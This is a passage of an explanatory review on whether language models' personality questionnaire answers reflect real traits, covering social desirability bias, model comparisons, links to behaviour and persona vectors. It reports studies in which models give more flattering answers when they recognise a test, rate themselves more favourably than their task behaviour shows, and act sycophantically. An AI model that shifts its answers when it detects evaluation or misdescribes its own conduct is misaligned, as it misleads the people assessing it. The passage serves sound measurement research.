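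People's scores agreed closely across the four versions, with a coefficient of 0.92 for extraversion. But Wang and colleagues' calculation leaves out any shift shared by everyone. If the sentence-completion version lowered every person's score by half a point, the coefficient would not change, so we can't use it to judge whether GPT-4o's shift is unusual.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by measuring the trait from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), this measure varied less than questionnaire scores across ten sets of prompts in all three models tested. That consistency is useful, but the measure could still be capturing something other than the trait.

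More recent models also answer consistently when a test is repeated but differently when its wording changes. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in Chinese and five times in English. With the language and item order fixed, the answers were highly reproducible, most of all in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Extraversion scores tended to be higher in Chinese than in English, and agreeableness and openness scores lower. The difference between languages was smallest in GPT-5.4 and larger in the Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.

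The models also gave no valid answer to 13% of the items (17% in English and 9% in Chinese). DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to answer 45% of the English items. On the Big Five extraversion scale, 25% of the items overall had no valid answer, so two extraversion scores from the same model may be averages over different questions.

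## Checking whether consistent answers distinguish one model from another

A balanced questionnaire distinguishes a trait from a habit of agreeing, but not from a habit of answering to look good, which psychologists call social desirability. A respondent with that second habit agrees with "Make friends easily" and disagrees with "Keep others at a distance", just as a friendly person would.

Suppose a respondent has no leaning on any trait but moves every answer one point from the midpoint towards the more flattering end. On agreeableness, it answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. After reverse-scoring, every answer is 4, so the trait score is 4 and the item spread is 0. On neuroticism, where a low score looks better, the trait score is 2 and the spread is again 0. These answers meet both of Jiang and colleagues' conditions on every trait.

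The formula that exposed the habit of agreeing does not help here. If d is the strength of the flattery, and g is +1 for traits where a high score looks good and −1 for neuroticism, each raw answer becomes

answer = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + kgd + noise

The flattery term changes sign with the key k, just as the trait term does. Comparing forward-keyed with reverse-keyed answers therefore gives θ + gd, and no number of extra items will separate θ from gd.

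### More questions, more flattering answers

One way to detect flattery is to change something that should affect how good a respondent tries to look but not the trait. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, changed how many questions a model received at once. They split a 100-item IPIP questionnaire into batches and started a new conversation for each batch, so the model never saw its earlier answers. These are GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials:

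| | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift that large would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it. When GPT-4 was asked one question at a time, its scores were slightly less flattering on every trait than those of the average person in Johnson's sample, though that sample answered a different set of items.

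Salecha and colleagues think models adjust their answers when they recognise a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and asked only one question, its answers shifted about as much as they did with five questions at once. A tendency to make answers match one another can't explain that shift, because there were no other answers to match, so recognition must explain at least part of the effect.

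All eight models shifted in the same direction. Between one question and ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Within each company's range, the larger or newer model shifted more. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

The researchers also rewrote the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed, which reduced GPT-4's shift to 0.37 points, compared with 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed. They conclude that a habit of agreeing cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have pushed the reverse-keyed scores the other way.

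A tendency to agree with items may not explain even the difference between the two versions. If it did, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have been between 0.37 and 0.76, but it was about 0.8. The reverse-keyed version used negations, and their awkward wording may have made its items less obviously flattering or unflattering.

GPT-4's profile depended on how many questions it received at a time, but a reliability coefficient would not have revealed this. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for every trait, so the answers were consistent by that measure.

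### Models with a reason to look good or bad

Psychologists study faking by asking people to make the best possible impression and comparing the result with their honest answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did this with nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once told to answer honestly and once told to look good. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores became more flattering on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant.

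The group then presented the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. Each pair matched two about equally flattering statements on different traits, and the model rated which was the more accurate description. The model therefore couldn't answer by favoring the statement that sounded better. Only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant.

With paired statements, the models' scores matched the intended profiles less closely than with rating scales, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above. This may be partly because the pairs gave 30 answers instead of 60. The models were also playing characters under instructions, so the experiment shows that paired statements limit flattery but does not measure how much flattery there is in a model's ordinary answers.

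Models also change their answers when nobody tells them to fake. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 1,000 everyday situations for each of three unattractive traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Each situation had four possible responses, two showing the trait and two not. In the baseline condition, they assured the models that the answers were private and would not be judged. In other conditions, they described a setting that gave the respondent a reason to look good or bad, such as a job application or a court's psychological evaluation.

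When the setting was a job application to a psychological treatment centre, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic responses. Settings that rewarded looking bad had weaker and more mixed effects. But an explicit instruction to appear ruthless raised most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points. The models could evidently give such answers, but a hint from the setting was often not enough to elicit them.

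Popa and colleagues interpret the changes as impression management, but the settings differ in the kind of person likely to be in them as well as in the reward for looking good. An applicant to a treatment centre is probably caring, and a manager about to cut jobs is probably tougher. A model that answered as the kind of person likely to be in each setting would produce much the same pattern.

Psychologists sometimes add a lie scale to questionnaires, a set of questions about small virtues that hardly anyone fully has. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports high scores for GPT-4o on such a scale and interprets them as high social desirability. But one of the human comparison samples scored even higher, so the result does not distinguish GPT-4o from people.

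### Whether a tendency to look good is a trait

Salecha and colleagues' study later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, and Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked* describes it for general readers. Zierahn and colleagues found in *Personality Without Persons?* that the training that turns models into assistants moves their Big Five scores in the socially desirable direction. A model trained to give answers people approve of may well give such answers about itself, even if it doesn't want to be liked.

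If a trait is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, a steady tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good could qualify. Psychologists already measure a similar tendency as a difference between people, using questionnaires such as the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. But it would be one trait rather than five. High agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism would be three measures of the same tendency, and none of the three labels would describe it well.

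Such a trait would also depend heavily on the situation. Someone may be charming at job interviews and brusque everywhere else for decades, but an interviewer who called this person charming would be wrong about most of their life. Similarly, GPT-4's agreeableness score of 4.41 may describe how it answers questionnaires and little else.

A flattering answer can also be accurate, as when a chatbot trained to be considerate rates itself as considerate. Self-descriptions cannot show whether a model is describing itself accurately or only flattering itself, but they can show whether some models give flattering answers more than others. Distinguishing one model from another is one of the six marks of a trait that Zierahn and colleagues list in their earlier paper. If every model gives flattering answers to about the same degree, a high agreeableness score does not distinguish GPT-5 from other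 chatbots.

### How much models differ

Early results suggested that models were very similar. *AI Psychometrics* (2024) gave the BFI to six English-language models and found their profiles "surprisingly homogeneous". *Personality Without Persons?* repeated the comparison with 244 models, using the one of five Big Five inventories that best covered the traits in language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

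How little that is depends on what makes up the other 97%. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average BFI scores for three OpenAI models, which can serve as a small example:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.58 | 4.06 | 3.78 | 4.24 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 4.27 | 1.98 |
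| GPT-5 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 3.10 | 4.27 | 2.11 |
| Humans | 3.98 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 3.66 | 3.04 |

About 96% of the variance among the fifteen model scores comes from the models' shared profile of high openness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Only about 4% comes from differences between the models, so someone who knew only their average profile could predict most of any single model's scores. Models can still differ clearly on one trait. GPT-5 scored 0.57 higher than GPT-4o on conscientiousness, far more than chance would produce over 20 runs per model.

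The five traits also did not vary independently across the 244 models. Four of them rose and fell together, so a model that scored higher than the others on one nearly always scored higher on the other three. This would happen if some models lean more strongly towards the flattering answer than others, though the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured could also contribute.

Other researchers report that models have distinct personalities. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok produced reproducible profiles with statistically significant differences. This doesn't contradict the 3% figure, because a statistically significant difference can still be small. If two models' scores vary by 0.12 from run to run and each model takes the test 100 times, a gap of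 0.05 between their averages is nearly three times its standard error. That gap would be statistically significant but too small to matter to anyone choosing between the models. The study also sorted the models into Myers–Briggs types, which split each scale in two, so two models with similar scores can get different types if their scores fall on either side of the split.

Shao and colleagues offer better evidence of real differences. The Big Five profiles of the nine models they studied covered only part of the human range, but each model had its own region within that part. The models' profiles across seven questionnaires were also distinctive enough to help identify them. Identification worked less well when the researchers compared a profile in one language with profiles in the other, so models were recognisable partly by how they responded in a particular language. Models also differ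 reliably on items written for chatbots. Contreras found that the broadest of five factors in such items amounted to describing oneself as a good assistant.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

If models differ mainly in one respect, that difference should also appear on questionnaires unrelated to the Big Five. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, empathy, self-esteem, values and inner speech. They presented one item at a time and gave each model a single score per questionnaire, with more weight on the items where the models' answers varied together.

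They then looked for principal components, which are weighted combinations of the 45 scores. The first component, the combination that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. With 50 respondents and 45 unrelated scores, the first component would account for about 8% by chance.

The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, not to all the answers. The researchers kept only the main pattern within each questionnaire, which may make the models look more one-dimensional than they are. Still, 32 of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the component, including those for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions.

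Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models towards one end more readily accept statements about feelings, bodily sensations and an inner life. Models towards the other end are less willing to accept these and more willing to accept statements that make the respondent look good. Command R7B, a small model, scored highest on the experience-claiming side (8.05), and GPT-5.4 Pro was at the opposite extreme (−10.34). Models from the same maker can score very differently. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.52 and −7.54.

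Two checks support this interpretation. In the first, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe experiences without claiming to have them. They built a score from the items on which the models disagreed less under this instruction, and it correlated with the original component at 0.86.

For the second check, three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much the item concerns inner life and how good it makes the respondent look (social desirability). The researchers could match 289 of these items to the component. With all six properties considered together, items more concerned with inner life tended toward the experience-claiming end (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and more socially desirable items tended toward the opposite end (−0.41). Social desirability was the stronger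 predictor of the two, although the component's nickname refers to inner life.

The six ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. None of the ratings measured a tendency to agree with items, which could also affect answers on all 45 questionnaires. That tendency probably doesn't fully explain the component, because it would push every item in the same direction. Items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work rose with the component, while items about impulsivity and loneliness fell.

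A model with a consistently low neuroticism score could be rejecting every statement about worry, panic and sadness because it is calm, because those answers look good, or because its developer trained it not to claim feelings. Its item spread would be small in all three cases, so the spread alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Individual differences in rating words

The best evidence that models differ in more than flattery and response bias does not come from a personality questionnaire. It comes from the word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected, 74.9 million in all, from ten models made by eight organisations. They treated each rating as a sum:

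rating = overall average + word + model + model's own view of that word + chance

A small invented example shows what the fourth part captures. Two models rate how masculine two words seem, from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine):

| | "Nurse" | "Engine" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Model A's ratings average half a point below the overall average. If it differed from the other models only in this way, it would rate "nurse" 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and "engine" 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. It actually rates them 2 and 6. The remaining differences, −0.5 and +0.5, are specific to how Model A rates these two words, after removing each word's average across models and Model A's general tendency to rate low.

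In the real data, agreement about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, nearly twice the 16.9% that came from the models' own views. To check that the method does not produce such views from noise alone, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings from models that had none, and the method attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to the models' own views. The 16.9% is based on single ratings made at temperature 1, which include a good deal of chance, so the share would probably be higher for ratings averaged over several runs.

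One possible objection is that Model A's ratings are further apart than Model B's only because Model A tends to use the ends of the scale, which is a response style rather than a view about nurses. Kriegmair and Wulff's formula removes a tendency to rate high or low, but not a tendency to rate far from the middle.

Predicting one quality from the other 13 largely rules out the possibility that models differ only in how much of the scale they use. If that were the only difference, every model's departures from the consensus would follow the same pattern, stretched or compressed, and another model's departures would predict as well as the model's own. Instead, a model's own departures predicted 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' did. With the raw ratings, which still included the consensus, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

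The 16.9% and the 3% are compatible because they measure different things. A Big Five score averages a model's answers, and averaging cancels the kind of difference Kriegmair and Wulff found. A model might rate one statement unusually high and the next unusually low, and still get the same extraversion score as every other model. Biesanz and colleagues found something comparable in students, whose individual patterns of high and low answers were informative in a way that the size of the spread was not.

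These differences in word ratings count as individuality because they recur when a model rates the words again, are specific to particular models, and cannot be reduced to a general tendency to rate high or low. They are not a Big Five trait like extraversion, which places respondents on a scale from low to high and implies something about how they behave around other people. A model's ratings of 100,000 words do not place it on a single scale, and they are about the words rather than the model itself.

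The differences may also have no practical consequences. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything a model does. Kriegmair and Wulff also point out that telling models apart is not enough to show that the differences matter, citing a program that identified with 97% accuracy which model had written a text, mainly from characteristic phrases and formatting.

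## Checking whether the answers predict what the model does

A model can learn from text alone which questionnaire answers go together. For example, it can learn from novels and advice columns that people who make friends easily seldom keep others at a distance. Answers that follow this pattern have a small item spread, even if they reflect nothing that affects how the model treats a user who is upset or mistaken. Whether the answers predict behavior therefore has to be tested separately. If a score measures a tendency to act in a certain way, models that score differently should act differently.

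Even in people, a Big Five score rarely correlates above 0.20 with any single behaviour, according to estimates cited in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in that behaviour, so a study can easily miss it.

### Six self-reported scores and five behaviours

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then gave the models text versions of psychological experiments. From research on people, they took the direction in which each score should go with each behaviour:

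| Behaviour | Task | Higher in people with more | Lower in people with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some carry penalties | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Stereotyping | Match names from two social groups with good or bad words | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
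| Overconfidence | Answer factual questions and state how confident the answer is | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Inconsistent confidence | Review the same answers and state the confidence again | Neuroticism | The other five |
| Sycophancy (conforming to the user's opinion) | Judge a moral dilemma, then judge it again after a user disagrees | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

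The researchers ran every test 27 times per model, varying the temperature and the system prompt. About 24% of the associations between a score and a behaviour were statistically significant, more than chance would produce. But only 52% of those significant associations had the same direction as in humans, when chance would give 50%. Higher self-reported agreeableness, for instance, went with less sycophancy among the six small models but more among the six large ones.

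Weak human correlations can't explain that near-chance result by themselves. If the true correlation were 0.20 and the 27 runs were independent, the estimate would have the right sign about 84% of the time. Across the six scores, the share of all associations with the right sign ranged from 45% to 62%. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, was clearly above chance, at 82%.

Testing models one at a time has a more serious problem. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on agreeableness in all 27 runs and gives in to the user in 80% of dilemmas every time. Its answers and behaviour agree, but neither varies between runs, so there is no correlation to find. The steadier a model's trait is, the less this method can detect it. Han and colleagues also report associations pooled across several models, which are mixed too, but a fairer test would compare many models.

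### Twenty-five models describing their own habits

Contreras made that comparison with the questionnaire about chatbot habits, so questions about human activities such as parties could not explain a poor result. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. The five resulting scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

The models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three AI judges rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

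| | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers of more help) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
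| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative. Random error in the ratings limits how strongly anything can correlate with them, but for guardedness that limit was still about 0.78. Raters could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' self-descriptions did not reflect this. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

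Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value possible given its noisier ratings. With 25 models, though, Contreras could not distinguish 0.40 from zero. The verbosity scale also has few reverse-keyed items, so a model's tendency to agree with statements could affect its score. Self-reported verbosity also hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

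The study is limited because people rated only about 12 replies per model, and 20 requests may not bring out every habit. The self-reports also disagreed with each other when the form of the question changed. Contreras wrote some items as statements to rate and others as short scenarios with four options, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07).

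### ActTraitBench and its human baseline

A model's failure to show a trait in a task is evidence of inconsistency only if the task involves that trait. To check that their tasks did, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried them on people first in *ActTraitBench*. Each task targets one facet from the BFI-2 questionnaire. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra they would pay for something, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 then scores the decision and the explanation from 1 to 5. The group revised or replaced tasks until people's scores correlated with their own questionnaire answers. The final 11 tasks had correlations of 0.21 to 0.54, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting tasks this way probably inflates those figures somewhat.

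They measured the gap between words and decisions by squaring the difference between the self-reported score and the task score for each trait, then averaging over the five traits. MiniMax M2.5, for example, rated itself 4.58 on agreeableness but scored 2.51 on the tasks. Its overall gap was 2.17, the largest of the 14 models. The gap for humans was 0.445, and 11 of the models exceeded it.

The human gap and the model gaps have different causes. People's average self-report and average task score differed by no more than 0.18 on any trait, so the human gap must come from some people rating themselves higher than their task scores and others rating themselves lower. The averages agree because the researchers rescaled the task scores to match the human questionnaire scores. The models mostly described themselves more favorably than their decisions suggested. All 14 rated themselves as more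 conscientious, and 13 rated themselves as less neurotic.

A small gap is not necessarily a good sign either, because two sets of scores near the middle of the scale will always be close together. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap, at 0.189, but its self-reported scores all lay between 3.00 and 3.17, and most of its task scores were not far from 3.

Flattering self-reports could still be useful, because if every model overstated its conscientiousness by one point, the scores would still rank the models correctly. We can check the ranking by correlating the two published scores across the 14 models. The correlations are −0.17 for extraversion, −0.10 for agreeableness, 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism and 0.08 for openness, with an average of −0.03. The corresponding correlations in people were between 0.38 and 0.56. Fourteen models are too few for any single correlation to be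 reliable, but the average is close to the 0.09 that Contreras found with different models, questions and tasks.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Answers predict behaviour better when the question names the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by several of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, compared Big Five items with items about the specific task, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a card game. Eleven models answered the questions and did the tasks in the same conversation. For risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as well as stated intentions do in people. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance.

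When a model states an intention and then does the task in the same conversation, its statement is still in the context, so some of the agreement between statement and behavior may come from copying. Asking a model to evaluate a policy also tended to make it adopt the policy. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and stereotyping.

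In the stereotyping test, the correlation within one conversation was −0.59, so a model tended to give more stereotyped answers in runs where it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers count this as coherence because research on people had led them to expect a negative link. The correlation could help someone forecast the model's behaviour, but it also means that anyone who believed the model's description of itself would be misled.

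The questionnaire failed to predict sycophancy for another reason. The models' sycophantic behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so there was no steady tendency to predict. In Contreras's study, by contrast, raters saw stable differences in guardedness that did not show up in the self-reports.

*AgentHabit* (2026) gives a moderately favourable result. It asked 14 models how they typically behave on 23 aspects of everyday tasks, such as what they do when a user's requirements cannot all be met. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But a model could beat random guessing just by describing how most AI assistants behave. A better baseline would be how well one model's answers predict another model's behaviour.

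### When a prompt supplies the trait

Evidence for a link between scores and behaviour is much stronger when researchers assign the model a personality. Judges recognised the intended trait in most of the essays that Jiang and colleagues collected, and the posts that Serapio-García and colleagues generated closely matched the questionnaire scores.

In ActTraitBench, Yang and colleagues told each model to play a person who was high on a trait (a target score of 4) or low on it (a target of 2), then measured how far its questionnaire answers and its decisions on tasks were from the target. Decisions that didn't change between personas would miss by at least 1 point on average, because the targets are 2 points apart. The decisions of all 14 models missed by less than that, from 0.32 to 0.92, so the personas did change them. For 12 of the 14 models, questionnaire answers were closer to the target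 than decisions were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed by 0.31 on the questionnaire and 0.54 on the tasks.

Han and colleagues found that persona prompts had much less effect on behaviour. They could clearly detect an agreeable persona from a model's self-reported agreeableness with all three styles of prompt they tried, but the rate of sycophancy gave weak and inconsistent results. A persona high in self-regulation changed the self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which the trait made a difference in people. The sycophancy test may not be such a task, since an agreeable person may well stick to a moral judgement when somebody disagrees.

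Part of the gap also seems to come from models not applying the persona to the situation. The average gap fell by 21% when Yang and colleagues had models state their personality, identify which traits the situation involved, and plan a consistent response before deciding.

These experiments don't test the model's default personality. As with the generated posts, the persona description is in the prompt both times, so agreement shows only that the model applies it in two places. Without a persona, any agreement would have to come from the model's training, and the correlations fall to about zero.

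### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a cause of behaviour in the numbers inside the model, its activations. *The Personality Illusion* describes work by Chen and colleagues in 2025 on persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to tendencies such as sycophancy or hallucination (stating made-up facts). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares activations in two groups, one showing the trait and one not:

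persona vector v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Imagine a model with only two internal numbers. They average (5, 2) during sycophantic replies and (1, 2) during other replies, so v is (4, 0). A researcher can monitor sycophancy by checking how far the first number has moved towards 5. They can also change it by adding a multiple of v:

new activation = old activation + αv

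Setting α to −0.5 changes an activation of (4, 3) to (2, 3), which should make the reply less sycophantic. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, where an activation has thousands of numbers instead of two.

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model more sycophantic and subtracting it makes the model less so, then activity along that direction affects the behaviour. No questionnaire can supply this kind of evidence, because a correlation between answers and behaviour doesn't show what causes the behaviour. Internal cause was the first of the six marks of a trait that Zierahn and colleagues listed, and consistent answers gave it only weak support.

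However, being able to strengthen or weaken a trait in a model's output does not show that the model has that trait. A vector for extraversion would show only that the model can produce extraverted text, which persona prompts had already shown. To find the model's own tendency, researchers would need to measure where its activity normally lies along the vector, in many kinds of conversation and with no persona. The vector's effect should also survive small changes in context, and for the Big Five it may not. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted Big Five scores and could shift questionnaire answers, but context from the prompt easily overrode their effect.

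Steering can also help explain why self-reports predict so little. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) searched four models for directions that changed how they described their appetite for risk, and for directions that changed how much risk they took. The two kinds of direction were nearly at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. A questionnaire would then measure something real inside the model, but not what governs its choices. The study covers only risk-taking, and other traits may work differently.

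### How far character training carries over

Developers also try to train a character into a model. If this training works as a person's upbringing might, it should also affect behaviour in situations it never covered. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained this way could describe itself as patient in every questionnaire but be patient only in the kinds of conversation covered by its training.

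Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved the model's behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. So did training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical difficulty. Examples of the desired behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and training worked better when it taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

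In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of the models' values before the usual training on behaviour. Two models that then received identical behavioural training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This gives some support to the view that a model can acquire a general disposition, because what the models learned went beyond the examples they had in common. But both projects concern values and safe conduct, so we can't tell from either result whether training for, say, extraversion would carry over as well.

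### Results that would count for or against a trait

Suppose researchers measure a trait in many models without personas, and measure the matching behaviour in separate conversations. The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | What it suggests | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers and stable behaviour, with the same ranking of models | A trait that the questionnaire measures | Perhaps verbosity, if a larger study confirms it |
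| Stable answers and stable behaviour, with unrelated rankings | A behavioural tendency that the questionnaire misses | Guardedness |
| Stable answers, but behaviour that changes with the conversation | No trait of that kind, only a stable self-description | Sycophancy |
| Answers and behaviour that agree only within one conversation or under a persona | Copying or following instructions | Stated intentions about sycophancy |

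The case for a trait would be even stronger if changing a model's activations along one internal direction changed both its answers and its behaviour, and if models that differ by default also had different activations along that direction. If answers and behaviour depended on separate directions, the questionnaire would be a less credible measure of the behaviour, but the model could still have a behavioural tendency.

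Such a study needs more models than anyone has yet compared on behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, the usual figure for one trait and one behaviour in people, researchers would need about 194 independent models. Measuring more behaviours reduces that number. If each of n behaviours correlates with the trait at r, and the behaviours correlate with one another at q, then

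correlation with their average = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)q)

If r and q are both 0.20, averaging 20 behaviours gives a correlation of 0.41, which about 45 models would be enough to detect. The models would have to be fairly unrelated, not several sizes of the same one.
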